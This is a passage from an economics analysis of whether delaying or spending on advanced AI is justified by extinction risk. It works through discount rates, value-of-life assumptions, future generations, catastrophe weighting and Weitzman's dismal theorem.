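s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

η is the percentage fall in extinction risk when spending rises by 1 per cent, δ is the risk itself, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. With a VSL of $10 million and consumption of $56,000 a year, v is about 180. If δ is 1 per cent and η is 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent, and s is very nearly the same.

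Jones's full calculation assumes a 1 per cent risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best policy in this baseline is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, and it was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations. Jones gives no weight to future generations in any of these calculations.

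The best amount was zero in 33 per cent of the simulations. By Jones's approximation, this happens when

ξ × T × WTP < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years of spending, and WTP is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline, this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending is five times less effective, it falls to 0.6 and the best amount is zero. The same happens if the risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

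The baseline result is inconsistent with the value of life Jones uses. Spending 15.8 per cent of a $56,000 income for ten years costs each person about $88,000 and lowers their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million per statistical life. The March 2025 version of the model seems to count the safety gained from ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. If all ten years of lost consumption are counted, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero. The simulations use the same formula, so their average is probably too high as well.

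Large spending can still be worthwhile in the corrected model if the risk is higher. At a 5 per cent risk, the median in the 2023 survey, the first dollar spent buys about $2.10 of safety, and the best amount to spend is roughly 8 per cent of GDP a year. Jones told Gilson (2026) that even a 1 per cent risk justifies "economically large" action. Whether it does depends on how much safety the money buys.

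Nobody has good evidence on that, so Jones's simulations let ξ take any value from 0 to 0.99 with equal probability. His model may also be too pessimistic about what the first few billion dollars would achieve. In the baseline, spending 0.1 per cent of a year's GDP, or about $31 billion, lowers the chance of extinction by only 1 in 290,000, a reduction worth about $12 billion. But Impatient_Longtermist cites an estimate that the world spent just over $100 million on AI safety in 2024. In a field that small, the cheapest and most useful work may still be undone. If the first $31 billion removed 1 per cent of the removable risk, it would prevent 17,000 expected American deaths, a benefit worth $170 billion.

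The same uncertainty affects a delay, which reduces risk by taking more time instead of spending more money. If $10 billion of extra testing and security work would remove as much risk as the 90-day delay without holding up the release, that work is the better choice. The delay would then be worth its $100 billion cost only if it removed enough of the risk that remains.

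## Discounting later effects and counting future generations

The break-even figure of 1 in 34,000 for the 90-day delay assumes that the catastrophe would happen almost immediately. If it would happen in 30 years, people today still bear the cost of the delay, and the analyst has to decide how much weight to give a death in 2056 relative to a dollar in 2026.

### The Ramsey rule

One reason to count later effects for less is that money can earn a return. At 3 per cent after inflation, $100 grows to $243 in 30 years, so anyone who will owe $243 then can cover it with $100 now. Another reason is that people will probably be richer, and an extra dollar does a rich person less good. The Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, combines this second reason with impatience:

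r = δ + γ × g

Here δ is impatience, the yearly rate at which society discounts wellbeing only because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and γ, the curvature of utility, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, a person with twice the income benefits half as much from an extra dollar.

Freeman and Groom (2026) report in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, which the British Treasury commissioned, that until 2026 the Treasury assumed impatience of 0.5 per cent, a γ of 1 and growth of 2 per cent. These values give a discount rate of 2.5 per cent, to which the Treasury added a percentage point for catastrophes and other risks. Without that addition, the rate would be 10.5 per cent if AI raised growth to 10 per cent. A dollar arriving in 30 years is worth 48 cents today at 2.5 per cent and 5 cents at 10.5 per cent.

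It seems to follow that the better AI works, the less a later catastrophe matters. But richer people also pay more for safety. The Department of Transportation assumes that the VSL rises in proportion to income, as Viscusi (2024), in *Peer Review of the Proposed Update of OMB Circular A-4*, notes. If ε is the percentage rise in the VSL when income rises by 1 per cent, the rate that applies to lives is roughly

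δ + γ × g − ε × g

With γ and ε both equal to 1, growth cancels out and only the 0.5 per cent discount for impatience is left. If the catastrophe is 30 years away and the VSL is fixed at $10 million, the 90-day delay has to remove a risk of 1 in 16,200 when growth is 2 per cent and 1 in 1,700 when it is 10 per cent. If the VSL rises with income, the figures are 1 in 29,400 and 1 in 29,700. An analyst who raises the discount rate for AI-driven growth but leaves the VSL at today's level therefore greatly overstates the risk reduction needed to justify the delay.

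The cancellation isn't always exact. Freeman and Groom recommend a γ of 1.25, within a plausible range of 1 to 1.5. With that value and an ε of 1, the discount rate for lives is 1 per cent if growth is 2 per cent, and 3 per cent if growth is 10 per cent.

### The official rates and the dispute over them

The 2003 Circular A-4, which is probably still in force, calls for results at discount rates of both 3 and 7 per cent. The 3 per cent rate came from the return on long-term government debt, and the 7 per cent rate from the average return on private capital. When a rule has important effects across generations, an agency may add a calculation at a lower but positive rate. EPA (2017) points out in its guidance that there is no definite point at which effects start to cross generations. Most Americans alive today will still be alive in 30 years, so a catastrophe then would harm both people alive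 now and future generations.

For the 2023 version, OMB (2023) averaged the yields on ten-year Treasury securities over 30 years. After inflation the average was 1.7 per cent, and switching to a different measure of inflation raised it to 2 per cent. OMB dropped the 7 per cent rate. For a catastrophe 30 years away, the choice of rate changes the 90-day break-even considerably:

| Discount rate | VSL stays at $10m | VSL rises 2% a year |
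|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 in 18,800 | 1 in 34,000 |
| 3% | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 25,400 |
| 7% | 1 in 4,500 | 1 in 8,100 |

The 2023 rate stays at 2 per cent until 2079 and then falls in steps to 1.1 per cent by 2164, because future interest rates are uncertain. For example, if the right rate is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 5 per cent for ever, $1,000 received in 100 years is worth $370 today at the first rate and about $8 at the second, or $189 on average. The single rate that gives $189 is 1.7 per cent, well below the 3 per cent average of the two. Over ten years, the equivalent rate is 2.8 per cent. The low rate matters more over long horizons because the value at the high rate is close to zero. OMB applied the same method to 100,000 simulated paths of interest rates. Arrow, Cropper and colleagues report in *How Should Benefits and Costs Be Discounted in an Intergenerational Context* that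 a panel of twelve economists who advised EPA in 2011 also found the case for declining rates compelling.

Critics of the 7 per cent rate say it makes prevention look almost worthless. The White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024) gives the example of a vaccine that prevents cancers decades later. A benefit of $4,500 in 40 years is worth about $300 today at 7 per cent, but about $2,000 at 2 per cent. Defenders of 7 per cent reply that a rule should do at least as well as the private investments it displaces. That is a fair test, but the Council of Economic Advisers (2017) observed that measured returns on capital also reflect risk, taxes and market power, so they may overstate what society gives up.

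The 2023 Circular dealt with displaced investment by adjusting the cost instead of the discount rate. Suppose half of the $100 billion cost of the 90-day delay would have been invested, and each dollar of lost investment counts as $1.20. The cost rises to $110 billion, and the break-even at 2 per cent moves from 1 in 18,800 to 1 in 17,100. Using a 7 per cent rate to account for the same investment would move the break-even to 1 in 4,500. Adjusting the cost is much easier to defend when the costs come now and the benefits decades later.

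Even economists who wanted a lower rate doubted OMB's method. Resources for the Future's *RFF Public Comments on Updates to Circular A-4 and A-94* agreed that 3 per cent was out of date but warned that the 30-year average had become unstable. The average was about 2 per cent for 1991 to 2020 and 1.7 per cent for 1993 to 2022. Viscusi suggested reporting results at both 2 and 3 per cent, partly because the Federal Reserve had held interest rates down and might stop doing so. He reported that Art Fraas and his coauthors wanted 3 and 5 per cent, and that Dudley wanted several rates but did not specify them.

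Freeman and Groom oppose reporting several rates. They want one rate for any given risk and time span, with a separate year-by-year account of the undiscounted effects so that readers can judge whether the policy is fair to later generations. Their main recommendation was a British rate of 3 per cent, which the government adopted in the October 2026 Budget, according to the University of York (2026). For AI, the yearly account would be useful whichever rate an agency has to use, because it would show whether a result depends on deaths next year or next century.

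The dispute has had large effects in climate policy. The official US estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide was $7 or less in President Trump's first term and $190 under President Biden. The Cato Institute's *How Should We Value the Future* attributes much of this difference to discount rates and argues that choosing a rate is partly an ethical decision.

### When extinction is part of the discount rate

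A benefit due in 30 years is worth nothing if everyone has died by then. This risk is one reason for the extra percentage point in the old British rate. Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) explain in *LawAI’s thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis* that the Treasury once defined that extra point as the likelihood of an event that wipes out all returns from a policy. If the risk of such an event is 1 per cent a year, a benefit due in 30 years has a 74 per cent chance of reaching anyone.

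Taken literally, 1 per cent a year means a 63 per cent chance of such an event within a century, far above most forecasts of extinction. But Freeman and Groom found that the figure combined existential risk with individual deaths and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified amounts. They kept the 1 per cent but justified it on the new ground that most public projects pay off best when the economy is doing well and people need the money least.

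An analysis of a bridge can take the chance of extinction as given, but a decision about AI may change it. If the discount rate includes the same 1 per cent for extinction under both "release" and "delay", the analysis misses the benefit of making extinction less likely. It also gives the perverse result that spending on next century's safety is less worthwhile when the world is more dangerous. A better method is to estimate the chance of survival separately for each option. Suppose humanity has a 95 per cent chance of surviving the next 30 years with an immediate release and a 95.1 per cent chance with a delay. A benefit of $1 trillion in 30 years then has an expected value of $950 billion with the release and $951 billion with the delay, before discounting for time.

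Both calculations should include dangers that the delay doesn't affect, though these make little difference over 30 years. If other causes create a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year, the break-even at a 2 per cent discount rate moves from 1 in 18,800 to 1 in 18,200.

Freeman and Groom advise against using a standard discount rate for projects that could change the economy's growth rate, or for effects more than 125 years away. They recommend that analysts instead model people's wellbeing directly under each option. Advanced AI could plausibly both change the growth rate and have effects that far in the future.

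### Protection as insurance

People buy home insurance even though they expect to pay more in premiums than they will get back, because the payout comes when they have lost their house and need money most. The same reasoning applies to public protection.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that halves everyone's income. One project pays $10 whatever happens. Another pays $100 after the disaster and nothing otherwise, so it also pays $10 on average. If γ is 1.25, an extra dollar does 2.4 times as much good after the disaster as it would without one. Measured in dollars at normal incomes, the steady project is worth about $11 and the protective one about $24.

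Freeman and Groom recommend a discount rate of 1.5 per cent instead of 3 per cent for projects like this. Their examples are preparations for pandemics and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. At the lower rate, the 90-day delay's break-even for a catastrophe 30 years away would move from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 21,800.

Whether the lower discount rate should apply to an AI delay depends on what the delay prevents. A cyberattack that cut off power for months would leave people poor, so preventing it would be insurance in the ordinary sense. Extinction would leave no survivors to be poor, and it might come after AI has made everyone rich. The argument for placing a high value on preventing it would then rest on how much those richer people would pay to stay alive, which the analyst should already have included by letting the VSL rise with income.

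The cost of a delay may need a similar adjustment. If AI's largest benefits come only in a future where it has made everyone much richer, each dollar lost in that future matters less than a dollar lost today. Adding up the lost dollars without this adjustment would then overstate the cost.

### People not yet born

Human extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the second loss is so much larger that safety should come far ahead of speed. Every year of delay in settling other star systems wastes energy that could have supported enormous numbers of people. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay would lose only a tiny fraction of those potential lives, while extinction would lose all of them.

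If humanity could last a billion years, with each year about as valuable as the next, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would save 10 million years on average, and so would be worth a delay of up to 10 million years. By the same reasoning, a 90-day delay would need to cut the risk by only 1 in 4 billion, even if people lost everything they would have enjoyed in those 90 days.

This argument depends on a near-zero discount rate on wellbeing. At 3 per cent a year, one death today counts as much as 2.6 million deaths in 500 years, which is very hard to defend to the people who would die. Parfit (1981) objected to such rates, arguing that a harm doesn't matter less just because it happens later. Later people may be richer, or the harm may be less certain, but an analyst can account for both directly.

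Winter and colleagues would use a zero discount rate for irreversible harms. Discounting assumes that people can invest a resource now and have more of it later, which is impossible for something that is gone for good. A well-known objection is that a zero rate for lives can justify endless postponement. If $10 million saves one life today and grows to $24 million in 30 years, waiting saves more than two lives, and the same argument will apply again in 30 years. This objection is serious for a vaccination programme but much weaker for extinction, because money saved for later is useless if everyone dies first.

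Bostrom's argument also depends on how long humanity would last after surviving AI. If other dangers bring a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction every year, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years, not a billion. The case for protecting the far future is therefore much stronger for people who expect the world to become very safe after the present danger passes.

Many people reject the argument for a different reason. They think we should make people's lives good but have no duty to create more people, and that someone who never exists has nothing to complain about. On this view, extinction is terrible because it harms the people who die. An awkward consequence is that a generation could escape all its duties to later ones by making sure that nobody was born.

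Even if future people matter greatly, a government may lack the authority to impose large sacrifices for them. It answers to living voters and spends their money, and Shulman and Thornley doubt that voters would accept such sacrifices. Winter and colleagues see the same facts as a reason to protect future generations, who have no vote. They want agencies to list future generations as a separate group when reporting who gains and who loses.

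A middle course is to value future people to the extent that living people care about them. Viscusi notes in *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis* that completely selfish people would give later generations no value, which would make the discount rate irrelevant. Most people aren't that selfish. Someone might pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk to their own life, and another $100 so that later generations could exist. Counting the extra $100 raises the benefit of removing an extinction risk of that size by 10 per cent.

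The table compares these views for an immediate catastrophe. Its figures use an assumed constant population of 340 million Americans and a value per year of life derived from the $10 million VSL as before.

| Whose lives count | How later years count | Cut in risk a $100bn delay needs |
|---|---|---|
| Living Americans | $10m per person | 1 in 34,000 |
| Living and future Americans | Discounted at 3% a year | 1 in 49,000 |
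| Living and future Americans | Discounted at 1% a year | 1 in 100,000 |
| Living and future Americans | Undiscounted, for 1,000 years | 1 in 835,000 |
| Living and future Americans | Undiscounted, for a billion years | 1 in 835 billion |

At ordinary discount rates, counting future generations changes the result much less than people on either side of the debate tend to suggest. At 3 per cent, it raises the value of preventing extinction by less than half. That increase is small compared with the uncertainty about how much risk a delay removes. Future people account for most of the total only at rates close to zero.

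In the last row, the $100 billion cost hardly matters, but a delay could still do more harm than good. If waiting let a careless rival catch up and raised the chance of extinction by 1 in a million, the harm would be more than 800,000 times the cost of the delay. Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument can almost ignore what users lose by waiting, but has to be right about whether waiting makes extinction less likely.

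## How much extinction risk faster growth could justify

The 90-day delay costs $100 billion only if AI improves the economy gradually. Some people instead expect AI to raise growth from about 2 per cent a year to 10 per cent. After 40 years at 10 per cent, people would be about 55 times as rich. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for gains like that.

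In his first model, people can run an advanced AI system for as long as they like and then switch it off. While it runs, consumption grows at a rate g of 10 per cent a year, and humanity faces a constant hazard rate δ, the yearly chance of extinction given that it has not happened yet. (In the Ramsey rule, δ stood for impatience.)

If the extinction risk is δ a year, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−δT). At 1 per cent a year for 40 years, the chance of survival is 67 per cent, so the total risk is 33 per cent. The total is less than 40 per cent because people can only go extinct in a given year if they survived the years before it.

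### When to switch the AI off

Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount every year for ever. Suppose people are considering one more year of running the AI. If they survive, they will be 10 per cent richer in every later year. But with probability δ, they lose all those years. If v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, the extra year is worthwhile as long as δ × v is less than g. They should stop when

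v = g / δ

Jones estimates today's v by spreading a VSL of $10 million over 40 remaining years. A year of life is then worth $250,000, or about six times the average American's annual consumption of $40,000. If δ is 1 per cent, the first year of AI brings people a gain worth 10 per cent of a year's consumption for every future year and an expected loss worth 6 per cent, so they should run it. If δ is 2 per cent, the expected loss rises to 12 per cent and they should never start.

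In the 1 per cent case, v rises as people get richer, and they should stop using the AI when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, the curvature of utility.

| γ | Best time to run the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 years | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% |

The γ of 1.25 that Freeman and Groom recommended for British policy gives about 13 years and a 13 per cent risk.

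These results depend heavily on the assumed hazard and value of life. Doubling the hazard from 1 to 2 per cent cuts the best time in the top row from 40 years to zero, and Jones describes both hazards as "completely made up". A higher value of life has the same effect. HHS values a year of life at $611,000. With consumption of $56,000, that makes v about 11, so people should never start even if δ is 1 per cent.

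### Why curvature matters so much

Jones uses a standard formula for the utility of a year of life:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c if γ is 1

Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's, and death has a utility of zero. Jones sets the constant ū so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption for any value of γ.

If γ is 2, ū is 7 and the formula becomes 7 − 1/c. Utility is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles and 6.9 if it rises tenfold. It can never reach 7, so no amount of consumption could make a year of life more than a sixth better than it is now. Utility also has a ceiling for any other γ above 1. Log utility also starts at 6, but it reaches 8.3 when consumption rises tenfold and can grow without limit.

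The ceiling also makes people stop sooner. As they get richer, each extra dollar benefits them less, but staying alive benefits them just as much. With γ at 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57 per cent. With log utility, it is 6 + log c, which reaches 10 only when people are 55 times as rich.

### A single gamble

In the second model, society either adopts AI for good or never does. Adoption carries a one-time risk of extinction, and if people survive it, growth is 10 per cent for ever. Without AI, growth is 2 per cent. For a γ of 2, the value of the future per person alive today, in years of current consumption, is

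7 / r − 1 / (r + g)

where r is the yearly rate at which later years lose weight. In Jones's main case r is 2 per cent, of which 1 point is ordinary mortality and 1 point is discounting net of births. The acceptable risk is the one that makes the gamble exactly as good as a future without AI. For 10 per cent growth, it is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 per cent.

| Future | r | Value | Acceptable one-time risk |
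|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, 2% growth | 2% | 325.0 | – |
| AI, 10% growth | 2% | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| AI, unlimited consumption at once | 2% | 350.0 | 7.1% |
| AI, 10% growth and half the mortality | 1.5% | 458.0 | 29% |

If γ is 1 or less, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for unlimited consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers a γ above 1.

The growth rates in the model are assumptions, but they matter much less when utility has a ceiling, as it does with γ at 2. The acceptable extinction risk is then 3.2 per cent if AI brings 5 per cent growth and 6.3 per cent if it brings 30 per cent. With log utility, which has no ceiling, the same increase in growth raises the acceptable risk from 18 to 67 per cent.

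### Why longer lives change the answer

Halving mortality from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent a year doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The ceiling limits the value of extra consumption but not the value of extra years of life. A year that better medicine adds is worth about as much as a year that extinction takes away, so people can reasonably risk some years to gain others.

Part of the benefit in the table comes from population growth, because Jones holds the birth rate constant while fewer people die. He uses another example to show that longer lives can justify large risks even without faster population growth. If the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, someone who counts every year of life equally would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of extinction.

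In Jones's model, people who care more about the distant future accept less extinction risk if AI only makes people richer, but more if it also halves mortality. Lowering the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points reduces the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent. At the lower rate, the weight on later years falls by 0.55 per cent a year without AI and by only 0.05 per cent with it, so the future with AI contains 11 times as many weighted years of life.

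This result depends on the assumption that nobody will ever halve mortality without AI. If ordinary medicine would halve it 30 years later than AI would, the 91 per cent falls to about 14 per cent and the 29 per cent in the table falls to about 15 per cent. They fall because the benefit of AI is then 30 years of lower mortality, which is still large, instead of a permanent reduction.

### Now, never or 90 days later

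Jones's cutoffs apply to a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it, with a risk that nobody can reduce. He accepts that waiting until AI is safer may be better than either. Jones later modelled spending that lowers the risk, and in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), safety research can lower the hazard.

People lose far less from a 90-day delay than from never adopting AI, so a much smaller cut in extinction risk can justify the delay. In the one-time model with a γ of 2 and 10 per cent growth, each person loses about 0.16 years of consumption, or $6,500, from the delay. For 340 million Americans that is $2.2 trillion, 22 times the cost in the base case. In an extinction, each of them would lose about 342 years of consumption. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by at least about 1 in 2,100, compared with 1 in 34,000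 in the base case. With log utility, the reduction has to be at least about 1 in 560.

At a γ of 2, a system with a 4 per cent chance of causing extinction would pass Jones's test, because the cutoff is 4.9 per cent. But waiting 90 days would still be better if it lowered the risk to 3.95 per cent, so passing the test is not a reason to release the system immediately. The $2.2 trillion is also far too high for a delay of one model, because it is the cost of delaying the whole acceleration in growth by 90 days.

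The first model also exaggerates the case for AI by assuming that the economy stops growing when people switch the AI off. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, which summarises and extends Jones's paper, allows 2 per cent growth without AI and spreads the danger over time. In one case, this cuts the AI's optimal running time from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2, a hazard of 1 per cent and a discount rate of 2 per cent, it falls from 4.5 years to zero.

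Jones also uses one average person to represent everyone, although poorer people have more to gain from growth and might accept more risk. He further assumes that a single planner decides for everyone. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models competing firms, which race to build the technology if the market is large enough, even though they expect success to leave them worse off. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) makes the broader objection that models which count only consumption, utility or survival leave out much of what would make life good in a post-AGI world.

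### Growiec and Prettner's stricter cutoff

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, analyse a similar one-time gamble and find that people should accept far less risk. In their main case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 per cent, and growth rises to 30 per cent after AI takes over the main economic and political decisions. The acceptable chance of immediate extinction is then 0.28 per cent, compared with 45 per cent under log utility.

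The 0.28 per cent figure comes mostly from an implausibly high value of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the level of consumption that people need to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. This makes a year of that person's life worth about 430 years of consumption, or $20 million, while Jones values it at six years of consumption. With Jones's value and Growiec and Prettner's other inputs, the acceptable risk is about 16 per cent.

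Their value of life also changes with γ. With log utility, a life is worth only about 11 years of consumption, so the drop from 45 to 0.28 per cent reflects a much higher value of life as well as more curvature. Jones avoids this by adjusting ū.

Growiec and Prettner also consider dangers that arrive later. An AI system might share human goals at first and drift away from them, or its side effects might build up. Even if extinction were certain to follow, people with a γ of 1.5 should still adopt AI as long as extinction was at least 196 years away. With log utility, 42 years would be enough. Few people would accept certain extinction in 42 years in return for faster growth, which is a good reason to distrust log utility, a 3 per cent discount rate, or both.

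Growiec and Prettner find that people with a γ of 1.5 should never adopt AI if the hazard keeps rising as people consume more. In Jones's model, even a small constant hazard greatly reduces the acceptable one-time risk. If γ is 2 and AI brings 10 per cent growth, a permanent extra hazard of 0.1 per cent a year lowers the value of the future with AI from 341.7 to 325.1, almost exactly its value without AI. The acceptable one-time risk then falls from 4.9 per cent to about 0.02 per cent.

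### When stopping is dangerous too

AI might instead eliminate an existing extinction risk from other causes. If that risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the acceptable one-time risk from AI in the same example rises from 4.9 to 9.6 per cent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that models of this trade-off usually treat stagnation as perfectly safe. Suppose today's technology poses a 0.2 per cent risk of existential catastrophe each year, and safer technology will end that risk in 100 years. The total risk over the century is 18 per cent. If all progress went twice as fast, the dangerous period would last 50 years and the total risk would be 9.5 per cent. If progress stopped, the total risk would reach 86 per cent after 1,000 years and keep rising. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that faster growth makes people richer and so more willing to give up consumption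 for safety.

Their argument works best for dangers that come from having a technology, such as nuclear weapons, rather than from developing one, as when a company trains an AI model whose abilities nobody knows. If each new AI model carries the same risk however quickly companies build it, building faster doesn't change the total risk, and stopping avoids the risk from every model not yet built. Jones's first model is closer to this case, because the danger ends when people switch the AI off.

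Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 draft also makes clear that the simplest version of the argument covers only a balanced acceleration of all technology. Speeding up a dangerous technology without also speeding up the tools that protect people from it can raise the total risk. A delay to frontier AI could therefore lower the risk if work on safeguards continues at full speed, but raise it if people needed the delayed systems to build the safeguards.

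## Deciding whether catastrophes deserve extra weight

A disaster that is certain to kill 3.4 million Americans has the same expected death toll as a 1 per cent chance of one that kills all 340 million. A standard analysis therefore values preventing either at $34 trillion. Many people would still consider the second worse because it could wipe out the whole country.

An analyst who thinks catastrophes deserve extra weight can raise the number of deaths in each event to a power above 1. With a power of 1.2, an event that kills 100 times as many people counts about 251 times as much (100^1.2). A 1 per cent chance of the larger event is then about 2.5 times as bad as the certainty of the smaller one.

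If a single death is still valued at $10 million, this weight makes each death in an extinction count as much as 51 separate deaths. The 90-day delay then breaks even if it cuts the chance of extinction by 1 in 1.7 million, instead of the 1 in 34,000 needed without the weight.

### Sharing a risk or concentrating it

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion as preferring the less spread-out of two risks that have the same expected deaths. The US President and Vice President show it when they take separate planes, so that one crash can't kill both. A family might sensibly do the opposite. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, a family of four must choose among four planes, one of which has a fatal defect that nobody can identify. If each takes a different plane, one will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they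 fly together, each still has a 1 in 4 chance of dying, but none will have to mourn the others.

A country facing extinction resembles both cases. Nobody would be left to grieve, but nobody would be left to carry anything on either.

Keeney (1980) showed in *Equity and Public Risk* that avoiding catastrophes conflicts with spreading risk fairly. Suppose a safety officer can either protect one of two workers completely and leave the other with a 20 per cent chance of dying, or give each a 10 per cent chance. Expected deaths are 0.2 either way, and equal risks are fairer. But if the two risks are independent, equal risks bring a 1 per cent chance that both workers die, which cannot happen if one is safe. The chance that both die is the product of the two risks, which for a given total is largest when the risks are equal. Anyone who always prefers the fairer split must therefore accept a higher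 chance that both workers die.

Keeney's proof assumes that people's risks are independent, but extinction would kill everyone together. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich extend the result to linked risks and work out when more equal and more closely linked risks make a situation more catastrophic. Delaying an AI system can raise a similar conflict between sharing risk equally and avoiding catastrophe. Releasing the system might expose everyone to the same small chance of extinction. Waiting might remove that chance but leave patients without a better treatment they needed, which concentrates the risk on people who are already ill.

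Extra weight can also go against what everyone would choose for themselves. In the opening comparison, if the 3.4 million victims are random, each American has a 1 per cent chance of dying under either option. With a power of 1.2, a regulator would rather let 2.1 per cent of the population die for certain than accept a 1 per cent chance of losing everyone, even though this more than doubles each person's risk of dying.

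Defenders can answer that a catastrophe destroys more than the lives it takes. Sunstein argues that losing 200 million Americans would cost society much more than a million times as much as losing 200. He is surely right, since hospitals, courts and farms would stop working too. But an analyst can estimate many of those losses directly and add what people would pay for later generations to exist. Using a power as well would count the same losses twice.

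### What people choose in surveys

Surveys and experiments mostly show people preferring the more catastrophic risk. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show this preference, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed. Regulators have sometimes assumed that the public is catastrophe averse. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that people seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare, severe ones, even when the small ones did more harm in total.

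In one of these surveys, 222 people considered whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground would be worse than the same number in separate accidents. Twenty per cent thought so, and 67 per cent thought the separate accidents were worse. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, found the opposite. They asked 118 people whether to sacrifice one unnamed person in a group of 100 or expose all 100 to a 1 in 100 risk of death, and 100 of the 118 chose the sacrifice. When other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 people chose the shared risk.

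Fairness probably explains much of this, since many people dislike dooming anyone. In one experiment, people almost always chose the option they called fairer. Wording also matters a lot. When Tversky and Kahneman described two responses to a disease that threatened 600 people, 72 per cent chose the certain result if the options were described in lives saved, but 78 per cent chose the gamble if they were described in deaths.

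These answers are poor evidence about AI. Most questions involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and people may not feel the difference between a large number of deaths and a much larger one. They may also react differently to dangers they dread and cannot control. A survey that included nuclear accidents found catastrophe aversion, whereas Rheinberger's own survey on road accidents implied a power of 0.84. With a power of 0.84, each death in an extinction would count about a twenty-third as much as a death that occurs alone, and the 90-day delay would have to remove a risk of 1 in 1,500 to be worthwhile. Powers of 0.84 and 1.2 give answers that differ more than a thousandfold, and nobody has evidence for either at this scale. An analyst should probably use a power of 1 for the main result and show the others separately.

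### The dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) reached a more extreme conclusion about catastrophes without giving any death extra weight. It showed that a guaranteed dollar in the future can have an infinite expected value today, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem. Taken literally, the theorem means that people should give up nearly everything they have to protect themselves against disaster.

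It combines two assumptions. The first is that an extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit as people approach having nothing. If the curvature of utility, γ, is 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much as before to someone who has lost 90 per cent of their consumption, and 10,000 times as much to someone who has lost 99 per cent. The second is that the risk is fat-tailed, meaning that the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger.

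Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of today's level is c^a. A smaller exponent a means a fatter tail. The table shows the chance of each loss multiplied by the value of a dollar after that loss, with γ set to 2.

| Loss of consumption | Value of a dollar | Chance if a = 4/3 | Product | Chance if a = 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | $100 | 4.6% | $4.60 | 1 in 1,000 | $0.10 |
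| 99% or more | $10,000 | 0.22% | $22 | 1 in 1 million | $0.01 |
| 99.9% or more | $1 million | 0.01% | $100 | 1 in 1 billion | $0.001 |

When a is 3, the worst losses add almost nothing, and a guaranteed dollar is worth $3. When a is 4/3, each step down the table adds more than the one before, and the total never settles. In general, the expected value of a guaranteed dollar is

a / (a − γ) if a is greater than γ, and infinite otherwise

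Weitzman's own model gives an infinite expected value under an even weaker condition. He assumes that we estimate the spread of outcomes from a limited number of observations, which include hardly any extreme disasters. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, we don't know its width, and averaging over all the possible widths fattens the tails. The fat tail is in the *logarithm* of consumption, so the chance of a disaster falls so slowly with its severity that any γ above zero makes the expected value infinite.

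William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, doubted that real risks have such fat tails. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he looked at ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He estimated *a* at about 4.2 for falls above roughly 15 per cent, and 2.4 for those above 70 per cent. He concluded that γ would have to be higher than economists normally find.

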